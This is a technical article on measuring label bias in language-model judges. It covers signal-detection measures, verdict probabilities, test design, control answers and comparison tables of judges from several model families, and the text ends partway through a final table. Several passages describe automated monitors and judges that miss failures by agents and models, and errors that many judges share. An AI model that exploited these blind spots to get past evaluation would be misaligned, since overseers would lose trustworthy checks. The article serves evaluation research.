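A lenient threshold can maximise accuracy when most answers are correct. For normal distributions with equal variance, accuracy is highest when *c* = ln[(1 − base rate) / base rate] / d′. This value is 0 on a balanced set, but −2.33 for judge A at a base rate of 92.5%. At that threshold, the judge would accept 99.8% of the correct answers and 96% of the incorrect ones. Judge A's actual *c* is −1.21, so it is too strict to maximise accuracy at that base rate. Whether its threshold is a fault depends on the base rate where people use it and on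 the harm each kind of error does.

Neither formula gives a finite value for a judge that accepts everything, because z(1) is infinite. If a judge accepts nearly everything, a single verdict can change the results substantially. Qwen3-VL-30B, which accepted nearly all the hard recordings of computer-using agents, has a d′ of about 0.1 on them. It seems to have rejected only one success out of about 85, and rejecting one more would have moved d′ to about −0.2.

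### Tracing the curve from verdict probabilities

A researcher who has access to a model's probabilities can trace the curve instead of assuming its shape. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) add up the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) that express "YES" at the point where the verdict begins, then divide by the total for "YES" and "NO". The researcher computes this figure for each labelled answer, then calculates recall and specificity at every possible cut-off.

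A model that always gives the same verdict can still score correct and incorrect answers differently. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. The model answered "YES" every time, so its J was 0. Yet the gap between its raw scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. The gap always favoured "YES", and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above the point at which the answer would switch. A threshold fitted on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested on the other raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

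The equal-normal model fits this case closely. Villuri and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.72 between the scores of valid and invalid conclusions, which implies an AUC of 0.89 and a best possible accuracy of about 80.5%.

The same model also answered "YES" to every question in a second task, about where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. With four to six moves, the score gap had an AUC of only 0.54, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states) reached 0.58. The verdicts looked the same as in the logic task, but here a new threshold would barely help because the model had almost no knowledge of the correct answers.

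Gulati and Wunder had three open models judge their own answers to mathematics problems. The probability each model gave to "YES" separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.87. If the probabilities for correct and incorrect answers were normally distributed with equal variance, no threshold could raise the balanced accuracy of the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, much above 64%. The strongest result, from Qwen2.5 7B on school-level problems, would allow about 79%.

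A model with a low AUC may still have information about the error. On the harder problems, a probe of Llama's internal states had an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.696 for Llama's own "YES" probability. Similarly, in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), probes predicted expert ratings of summaries better than the judges' own scores did in seven of eight cases. But a probe learns from labelled answers and may pick up cues that the judge never uses. When Gulati and Wunder trained their probe on one set of problems and tested it on another, with some technical settings also changed, it did worse than the judge's own probability in five of six cases. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which is mostly about judges choosing between two answers, reports that probes lose most of their advantage on tasks where superficial features do not predict the human labels.

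### When the probabilities mislead

Verdict probabilities are informative only if they are read at the point where the model gives its verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that three Qwen3 judges did not begin their responses with a verdict for 12% to 49% of the pairs of answers they compared. In those cases, reading a verdict from the first token anyway mostly picked whichever answer was presented first.

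Judges that reason before giving a verdict cause a different problem. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of fact-checking, one such judge had already made its decision in its written reasoning, so the median probability of the verdict that followed was 1.000.

Some models are nearly certain of their verdicts even without reasoning. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a Gemma model often gave the losing verdict a probability of around one in ten billion. The study uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two verdicts' probabilities, because they preserve differences that are lost when a probability rounds to 1. The Gemma and Llama models' scores were still too close to all-or-nothing to tune a threshold on.

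When a provider hides the probabilities, confidence ratings can be used instead. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports pilot work in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model recognised more than 16% of the AI messages with any of the five prompts, but the confidence ratings showed that the causes differed. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked the messages with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.90, so it had useful information but a badly placed threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had AUCs of 0.20 to 0.34, so it tended to rank AI messages as more human than the human ones. A badly placed threshold cannot explain an AUC below 0.5, because moving the threshold does not change the ranking.

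A researcher might also try to trace the curve by changing a setting and treating each value as a new threshold, but this works only if the setting doesn't affect discrimination. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, on three models over 168,000 trials and found that it changed both the criterion and the AUC.

### Asking whether the judge saw the problem

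*Cherry-pick Override* tests this more directly. Judges had to classify the evidence for each claim as supporting, refuting, conflicting or insufficient. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side on 44 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. In a new conversation, the study asked the model whether the same evidence contained material on both sides, and required a quotation for each. The model found both sides for 29 of the 44 claims, but for only 7.5% of the one-sided claims that it had judged correctly.

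The separate question draws attention to the conflict, so the model may not have considered both sides when it gave its original verdict. In a stricter test, the judge had to list the evidence for and against each claim before ruling. GPT-5.6 Terra again chose a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of these it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 gave similar results in both tests. Two other judges often failed to recognise conflicts they had reported, so the study draws no conclusion from their answers to the separate question.

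### FriendBench

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used d′ and *c* outside judging, to compare people with language models at deciding from a 20-second clip of a conversation whether two people already knew each other. There were 48 familiar pairs and 48 pairs of strangers, all discussing the same kind of icebreaker question. The researchers tested 26 models and about 90 people for each format (text, audio, and video with sound), and took the majority vote of the people who saw each clip.

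| | Accuracy | Familiar pairs recognised | Strangers recognised | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, human majority | 71.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| Video, best model (Gemini) | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% | 1.12 | 0.77 |
| Audio, human majority | 63.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Audio, best model (Gemini) | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% | 1.21 | 0.86 |

"Familiar" is the signal here, so a positive *c* means a bias towards answering "strangers". The differences in accuracy between the best models and the human majority were not statistically significant, but people used both answers about equally, while the best models heavily favoured "strangers".

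Girard and colleagues call this a difference in "effective prior", meaning that the models act as if strangers were more common than they are. According to the formula for the best threshold, the video model behaved as if there were about 2.4 pairs of strangers for every familiar pair. With a neutral threshold and the same d′, its accuracy would have been about 71%, almost the same as the human majority's.

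Girard and colleagues also say that the difference is not due to discrimination. That fits the video results, but in audio the model's d′ was nearly twice the human majority's. With only 48 pairs of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.3, so both the audio gap and the close match in video could be due to chance.

One audio model, Voxtral, called every pair familiar. A rate of 100% has an infinite z-score, so Girard and colleagues added half a response to each count and one to each total, which gave Voxtral a d′ of 0 and a *c* of −2.32. With this correction, the size of *c* for a model that always gives the same answer depends only on the size of the test. If Voxtral had called every pair familiar in a test with ten times as many clips, its *c* would have been about −3.08.

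## How should a judge be tested for label bias?

Recall and specificity are only as trustworthy as the labelled answers behind them. If a test contains few incorrect answers, or only blatant ones, a lenient judge can look strict. The basic procedure is:

1. Collect answers like those the judge will mark in use, and have people label each one without seeing the judge's verdict. Leave out any answers that helped in writing the judge's prompt.
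2. Count the incorrect answers and collect more if there are too few. Two hundred is a reasonable target.
3. Run the judge exactly as it will run in use, with the same model version, prompt, worked examples, reference answers and settings.
4. Fill in the two-by-two table, with an extra row for replies that contain no verdict.
5. Calculate the base rate, acceptance rate, accuracy, recall and specificity.
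6. Set these figures beside those of a judge that always accepts and one that always rejects. Neither needs running, because their accuracies are the base rate and 1 minus the base rate.

The third step matters because leniency can change with the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judges whether a reply broke a rule, giving them either that rule alone or a longer list that included it. In one reply, a chatbot encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking a rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains the same rule. Almost all the inconsistencies were of this lenient kind, and they became more common as the list grew. A researcher who tests a judge on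 one rule at a time and then gives it the full list will overestimate how many violations it catches.

Changing the worked examples in the prompt made Ahmad and colleagues' video judge far less lenient. A test with only one set of examples can't separate the judge's own bias from the effect of the examples, so it is better to test several sets and report the range of results.

### How many incorrect answers are enough?

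Specificity is a share of the incorrect answers, so adding correct answers does nothing for its precision. A judge that catches 2 of 8 errors and a judge that catches 50 of 200 both have a measured specificity of 25%, but the second figure is far more certain. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error around a proportion, shows by how much:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

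Here p is the measured specificity, n is the number of incorrect answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 7% to 59% for 2 of 8, and from about 19.5% to 31.4% for 50 of 200. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples. It gives a lower limit of −5% for 2 of 8. For a judge that caught none of eight errors, it gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's upper limit is 32%.

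The interval is widest when specificity is near 50%. In that case, a margin of 10 points either way requires testing the judge on about 92 incorrect answers, and a margin of 5 points requires about 380.

Finding enough incorrect answers can take a lot of labelling. Jain and colleagues had labels for nearly 6,000 items of feedback on student programs, but only 453 were invalid. At that rate, a researcher would have to label about 2,700 items to find 200 invalid ones. Claude Opus 3 had written just 40 of the 453, so testing a judge on a single model's feedback can leave even fewer. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, the benefit of extra labels for choosing between judges mostly levelled off at 1,000 to 2,000 labels. Measuring specificity can take more than 1,000. If only 75 of 1,000 labels are for incorrect answers and the judge catches a quarter of those, the interval for specificity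 runs from 17% to 36%.

The Wilson formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful when many of them respond to the same question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic marking, cites a correlation of 0.53 between marking failures on eight answers to the same prompt. If a judge's errors were that closely related, 200 incorrect answers to 25 questions would provide only about as much information as 42 independent ones. Adding questions therefore improves the estimate more than adding answers per question.

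Adding incorrect answers to a test does not bias recall or specificity, as long as they are typical of the errors the judge will encounter. But it changes accuracy and the acceptance rate, so those need recalculating for the base rate expected in use. Looking for errors among answers the judge has already rejected is a mistake, because the judge has already caught every error found that way. Discarding correct answers to balance the set merely wastes the time people spent labelling them, as Collot and colleagues point out.

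### Natural and planted errors

A natural error is a mistake that a model made while trying to answer. A planted error is one that a researcher added on purpose, for example by changing a name in a correct answer. Planting errors takes little work, and the researcher usually knows which answers are wrong and why.

Planted errors can make a judge look better than it is, because they are often easier to spot than ordinary mistakes. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor the output of MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The judges raised so many false alarms that the team made them harder to trigger, partly by running a judge several times on the same output and raising an alarm only if every run failed it. The share of alarms that were genuine rose from 0.6% to 49%. To check that the judges still worked, the team gave them a synthetic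 set of egregious failures, and all 21 caught every one. This is good evidence that they still catch such failures, but it doesn't show how many ordinary mistakes they now miss, and requiring unanimity is most likely to let through the borderline ones.

A judge's measured specificity can depend on which kinds of error the researcher plants. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo caught wrong names far more often than vague answers. Its specificity would be about 98% if a researcher planted only wrong names, but 66% if half the errors were wrong names and half were vague answers.

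Gupta and Joshi mention AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics solutions, as an exception to the usual tendency to accept answers. It accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But the incorrect solutions in that test were synthetic corruptions, so the model might accept many more of the errors that other models make naturally.

Planted errors can also make a judge look worse than it is. A single altered step in a long proof may be harder to spot than any error a real model makes, so a judge that misses it may still do well in practice. Some alterations leave the answer correct, so the judge is right to accept it.

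Natural errors avoid these problems, but they are scarce and their labels are less certain. They also represent only the models that made them, so a test set built from last year's models may be a poor guide to how well a judge catches this year's mistakes. The main estimate of specificity should still come from natural errors, with results on planted errors reported separately. If a judge catches nearly all the planted errors and few of the natural ones, the planted ones were too easy.

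### Several answering models and levels of difficulty

Thakur and colleagues collected answers to the same 400 questions from nine models. Human labelers marked 91.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers correct and 56% of those from the chat version of Llama-2 7B, which leaves 34 incorrect answers from GPT-4 Turbo and 176 from Llama-2. If a researcher pools the answers from all nine models, the weak models supply most of the incorrect ones, so the pooled specificity mainly measures how often the judge rejects weak models' incorrect answers.

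A judge may be much less accurate on answers from strong models than on answers from weak ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the specificity of a judge without reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model got stronger. The direction of the error can also change. In Thakur and colleagues' results, a small judge, Gemma 2B, gave the base version of Llama-2 7B a score 17 points higher than people did, but gave the chat version of Llama-2 13B a score 15.5 points lower than people did. Averaging the two errors would make the judge look almost unbiased. A test should therefore report recall and specificity separately for each answering model, with an uncertainty interval for each. The intervals matter because the strongest model usually gives the fewest wrong answers from which to estimate specificity.

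Difficulty affects recall too. The judge whose specificity fell to 0.17 also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A test made up of easy questions would have missed nearly all of the judge's false rejections. A simple way to grade difficulty is to measure the share of answering models that get each question right.

### Control answers

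Control answers are artificial answers that are known with certainty to be correct or incorrect. They need almost no labelling, and because each is so simple, a wrong verdict suggests a specific fault in the judge.

| Control answer | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer, word for word | Correct | The judge cannot do the basic comparison, or has misunderstood the task |
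| The reference answer in another form, such as "0.5" for "1/2" | Correct | It rejects answers for their notation |
| "Yes" or "Sure" | Incorrect | It may be marking something other than the answer |
| The question repeated | Incorrect | Words shared with the question are enough for acceptance |
| A single colon | Incorrect | It accepts answers with no content |
| The right answer to a different question | Incorrect | It accepts anything that looks like an answer |

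Thakur and colleagues used the verbatim reference, "Yes", "Sure" and the repeated question as control answers. Some judges failed many of these controls despite agreeing fairly well with people on real answers. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a judge given an irrelevant reply such as "Sure" may mark one of the reference answers instead, and so call the reply correct. A lone colon is a realistic control, since Gupta and Joshi report that some judges have approved it as a response. "Yes" works as a control only if none of the questions can be answered with yes or no.

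Another useful control is to reverse the judge's question, as Dong and colleagues did. This distinguishes a bias towards the word "Yes" from a bias towards accepting answers.

Control answers belong outside the main two-by-two table, because including them would usually raise both recall and specificity. Judging them correctly is a minimum requirement, since a judge can reject every answer that is only a colon and still accept most real errors.

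### Replies without a verdict

Judges sometimes ramble, refuse or break the required format, and many scripts silently count any reply they can't read as one of the two verdicts. If the example judge, with a recall of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, gave no verdict on a random tenth of the answers, counting those as "incorrect" would lower its measured recall to 0.86 and raise its measured specificity to 0.325, making it appear stricter than it is. A script that searches for the string "correct" can make a judge appear more lenient, because it also matches "incorrect" and so counts both verdicts as acceptances.

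Jain and colleagues were missing 9.7% of their verdicts. They combined 14 judges by marking feedback as valid only if at least eight called it valid, so a missing verdict counted as a vote for "invalid". The worst error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 14.8 percentage points. They then repaired the data by treating "incorrect" as "invalid", matching text that differed by a few characters, and matching ranges of line numbers by their first line. These repairs cut the missing verdicts to 3.5% and the worst error to 4.8 points.

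Leaving out unreadable replies is better than assigning them a verdict, but it can still distort the result if the judge fails mostly on long or difficult answers. A safer approach is to repeat the request once, report the remaining failures in their own row, and calculate recall and specificity twice more, counting all the failures first as "correct" and then as "incorrect". If the two results are close, the failures have little effect on the scores.

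### Wrong and disputed labels

When incorrect answers are rare, even a few mistaken labels can distort measured specificity. Suppose a test set has 925 correct and 75 incorrect answers, and people mislabel 1.5% of each kind. About 14 correct answers are then among the roughly 88 labelled incorrect. A perfect judge accepts those 14, so its measured specificity is only 84%, while its measured recall stays above 99%.

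Labels that come from matching answers against a reference can be much less accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of the model answers marked wrong were actually right, because the references were incomplete or the matching had failed. A judge that correctly accepted those answers would appear too lenient.

Rechecking only the answers on which the judge and the label disagree biases the results in the judge's favor, because it can clear the judge of apparent errors but can't reveal errors that the judge and the label share. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well helps estimate how common those shared errors are.

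People also disagree about what counts as correct. Thakur and colleagues had three people mark 1,200 answers before relying on one marker per answer. Markers could write "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" to flag an answer for review. The guidelines told them to mark vague answers, such as "December" for "December 20", as incorrect. The main prompt for the judges did not include this rule, so some of the judges' apparent leniency towards vague answers may come from the different instructions. The judge and the human markers should get the same rules. Where people still disagree, the results are worth reporting with and without the disputed answers.

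### Google's guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing judges that Google set out in October 2026. The first part measures stability by giving the judge the same output several times and checking how much its scores vary. The second compares its verdicts with those of human experts. The third uses several judges. Either each judge scores a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, or at least two different models judge the same output and their verdicts are checked for disagreement.

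Only the comparison with experts tests for label bias. A judge that accepts everything is perfectly stable, and two lenient judges will agree when they accept the same wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that together they are worth about two independent votes. Google rightly warns that even when compared with experts, a lenient judge can seem accurate if most of the test items are valid. It recommends a chance-corrected measure of agreement, which would expose a judge that accepts everything but would not show whether a less extreme judge is too lenient or too strict.

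Google's documentation for developers is less consistent. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a judge model* offers balanced accuracy and a confusion matrix (the two-by-two table). It also offers a "balanced" F1 score that weights each class by its size, so a judge that always accepted would score 0.89 on a set where 92.5% of the answers are correct.

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 labelled examples, such as 10 passes and 20 failures, some obvious and some subtle. One subtle failure is a bright yellow colour scheme for a dental practice, which might remind customers of stained teeth. Its advice to include more failures than passes is good. So is its advice to keep 20 further examples for a final test, because people adjust the prompt until the judge does well on the first set.

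The suggested target, however, is 85% plain agreement. With 10 passes and 20 failures, a judge can exceed that by accepting every pass and rejecting 16 failures, or by rejecting every failure and accepting only 6 passes. The confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58% to 92%. Chrome for Developers also advises drawing 30 examples at random, with replacement, at least ten times, and considering the judge unreliable if its score varies widely. But if the verdicts stay the same, the variation depends only on the score and the number of examples drawn. With draws of 30, every judge with 85% agreement would show a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so a wide spread mainly means that the test is too small.

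### A specimen report

The figures below are invented. They come from applying the example judge's recall and specificity to 800 natural answers, each to a different question. The base rate is 75%, meaning that 600 of the answers are correct. The judge's accuracy is only about three percentage points higher than that of a judge that accepts every answer.

| | Judge | Always accepts | Always rejects |
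|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 576 of 600 | 600 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Incorrect answers rejected | 50 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Base rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Acceptance rate | 90.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 75% | 25% |
| Recall (95% interval) | 96% (94.1% to 97.3%) | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 25% (19.5% to 31.4%) | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 50% | 50% |

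The rest of the report covers the checks that a single pair of rates would hide.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Human labels | Two people marked every answer and agreed on 97%; a third settled the rest |
| Replies without a verdict | 8 further answers (5 correct, 3 incorrect); specificity is 24.6% if all count as "correct" and 26.1% if all count as "incorrect" |
| Specificity by answering model | Weak: 36 of 110 (33%); medium: 11 of 60 (18%); strong: 3 of 30 (10%) |
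| Recall by difficulty | Hardest quarter of questions: 88 of 100 (88%); all others: 488 of 500 (98%) |
| Other sets of prompt examples | Specificity of 18%, 29% and 41% with three other sets |
| Planted errors | Rejected 94 of 100 |
| Control answers | Accepted the verbatim reference 99 times out of 100; rejected the repeated question 97 times and "Sure" 91 times |
| Second run on the same answers | Same verdict on 98% |

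## How do model families compare?

When researchers ask for yes-or-no verdicts, judges from every large model family tend to accept too many wrong answers, though a few models tend to reject too many correct ones instead. Judges from the same company can differ from each other as much as judges from different companies do.

### Llama, Mistral, Gemma and GPT on trivia

Thakur and colleagues made an early comparison across families in 2024. They had 11 language models mark replies to 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Every judge saw the accepted answers. The judges were seven Llama models from Meta, Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 2B, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and JudgeLM-7B. The number before the "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

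Percent agreement with people barely separated the judges. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers, but its Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. The best judge, Llama-3 70B, had a pi of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for human markers. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave an answering model a score more than 10 points away from its human score, while judges with a pi above 0.80 stayed within about 5 points.

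A judge could rank models correctly even when its scores were wrong. One baseline, a script that accepted any reply containing a reference answer, had a pi of only 0.64 but ranked the nine answering models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Mistral 7B had a rank correlation of 0.98 and a pi of 0.66.

Thakur and colleagues published estimates of P_c (the chance that a judge determines the right verdict without guessing) and P_plus (the chance that it says "correct" when it guesses) for eight judges. The last two columns are calculated from those estimates.

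| Judge | Scott's pi | P_c | P_plus | Implied recall | Implied specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
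| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Seven of the eight models lean towards accepting answers. These estimates don't support Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that small models do so more than large ones. Llama-2 70B has a higher P_plus than Llama-2 13B, and the two Llama-3.1 models have the same P_plus. The larger Llama-3.1 model catches more wrong answers because its P_c is higher, so it guesses less often.

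The results on the control answers are consistent with the estimates. Most judges rejected a reply that merely repeated the question, but a larger number wrongly accepted "Yes" and "Sure" than accepted the repeated question. Llama-2 70B accepted a notable number of these control answers, as expected of a judge that labels answers "correct" whenever it is uncertain.

One of their results seems to suggest the opposite, since the judges that agreed best with people tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances. Under the guessing model, this happens whenever the base rate is higher than P_plus. GPT-4 Turbo's P_plus is 0.69, so on a set where 80% of the answers are correct, it would make more false rejections because correct answers outnumber incorrect ones four to one. Counts of the two kinds of error therefore show which way a judge is biased only if the base rate is known.

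### Fourteen judges on feedback for student programs

Jain and colleagues found a much stronger bias in October 2025. They had 14 models correct the same 366 faulty Python programs, written by high-school students for 69 assignments, and write feedback on specific lines. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, including its own, which should have produced about 193,000 verdicts.

The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and ranged from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, the corrected program, the test results and the feedback. It had to list the student's mistakes, compare them with the corrections, and label each piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid" with a short analysis.

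People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Of the 453 invalid items, 362 made a wrong suggestion and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program. The definition of "valid" was generous. It covered 5,520 items, 900 of which only suggested stylistic improvements or explained code that needed no explanation.

Most judges had a recall above 96% and a specificity below 25%. Even the least lenient, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recall of 83.8% and a specificity of only 53.5%.

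The judges also missed many of the same errors. Even after the researchers repaired many of the missing verdicts, 26% of the invalid items got past all 14 judges (a figure caption puts it at 29%), and only 2% were caught by all 14. If Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the items, the other thirteen judges caught 15% each, and the judges' misses were unrelated, only about 6% of the items would get past all of them. Combining judges from different companies therefore helps less than their number suggests.

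A model's general reputation did not predict its specificity. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary from the Singapore group behind the study, warns that a high Elo rating doesn't predict good judgement. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

Although the judges were generally lenient, the largest error in a score was an underestimate. People marked 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. A judge can overestimate a score this high by at most 7.2 points, but an underestimate can be much larger if the judge rejects valid feedback or a script loses verdicts.

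The very low specificity may not be entirely due to the models. The worked example in the judges' prompt showed feedback labelled "valid", and Ahmad and colleagues made a judge much more lenient by filling its prompt with mostly positive examples. Unlike judges of trivia answers, these judges also had no list of acceptable feedback to compare against. All 14 judges faced the same conditions, though, so neither factor explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the rest.

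### Twenty-seven judges on the same recordings

Sun and colleagues' July 2026 test of computer-use judges is the broadest comparison of recent models. Each judge saw an agent's last five screenshots and the full text of its actions and reasoning. The agents had succeeded in 43% of the 1,019 recordings and in 30% of the 284 hard ones. Figures below are percentages, except the gap, which is recall minus specificity in percentage points. A positive gap means the judge leans towards accepting.

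| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Gap | Recall, hard cases | Specificity, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 27.8 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 87.9 | −1.1 | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.1 | 93.8 | 80.2 | 13.6 | 79.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.3 | 97.0 | 71.1 | 25.9 | 95.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | −19.2 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
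| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 0.3 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.2 | 82.5 | 87.2 | −4.7 | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 4.0 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | −6.3 | 47.7 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 | 87.7 | 5.0 | 72.1 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 2.2 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
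| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3 | 95.5 | 74.0 | 21.5 | 90.7 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0 | 96.6 | 79.8 | 16.8 | 86.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8 | 95.7 | 81.8 | 13.9 | 81.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 | 99.8 | 59.9 | 39.9 | 100.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 53.5 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0 | 99.1 | 54.9 | 44.2 | 97.7 | 2.5 |
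| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 97.4 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 92.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 82.2 | 92.4 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 83.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 96.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 89.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 16.6 | 91.9 | 43.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 79.2 | 16.3 | 83.7 | 42.1 |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 83.3 | 98.5 | 72.1 | 26.4 | 96.1 | 24.3 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 82.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 17.6 | 70.9 | 31.8 |
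| Intern-S2-Preview | 80.6 | 98.4 | 66.9 | 31.5 | 94.2 | 16.8 |

On the full set, a gap of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. By that standard, three judges (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) leaned towards rejecting answers, a few were close to neutral, and the rest leaned towards accepting them. GPT-5 was neutral on the full set but clearly strict on the hard cases.

In Sun and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted about 45 failures, so false acceptances of all kinds made up 28% of its mistakes. This contradicts their statement that accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common error and made up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes.

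### Do size, generation or family predict the lean?

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 distinguish successes from failures about equally well, as measured by Youden's J (0.66 and 0.65). But GPT-4o accepts nearly all successes and almost a third of failures, while GPT-5.2 rejects more than a quarter of successes. Both models come from OpenAI, so a researcher could not have predicted from the developer alone which error to expect.

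The average gap is about 5 points for the Claude models, 6 for the GPT models, 14 for Gemini and 33 for Qwen. Differences between the four family averages account for about half of the variation among the 23 judges in those families. Without Qwen, that share falls to 9%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the recordings came from Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen agents, so no GPT judge was grading a model from its own family.

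Newer models are usually better judges, but they are not always less lenient. The gap was 28 points for GPT-4o, −1 for GPT-5, −19 for GPT-5.2, 0 for GPT-5.4 and 4 for GPT-5.5. Google's Flash models changed more steadily. Over three generations, their recall stayed at about 96% while their specificity rose from 74% to 82%, so they caught more wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones.

Leniency did not vary consistently with model size. In the GPT-5 line, smaller models were more lenient. But GPT-5.4-mini was stricter than GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, was the only strict one. Qwen3.5 122B was more lenient than the 27B and 35B versions.

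Overall skill, measured by J, predicts a judge's lean somewhat better. Across all 27 judges, J has a correlation of −0.66 with the gap, so weaker judges tend to be more lenient. Without the three Qwen3-VL models, the correlation is only −0.31. It is also partly arithmetic, because when recall is close to its maximum, any loss of specificity both lowers J and widens the gap.

### Other recent comparisons

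In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges saw the reference answers, and each was between 94% and 98% accurate. The researchers measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that were false acceptances.

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptances as a share of errors |
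|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97% |
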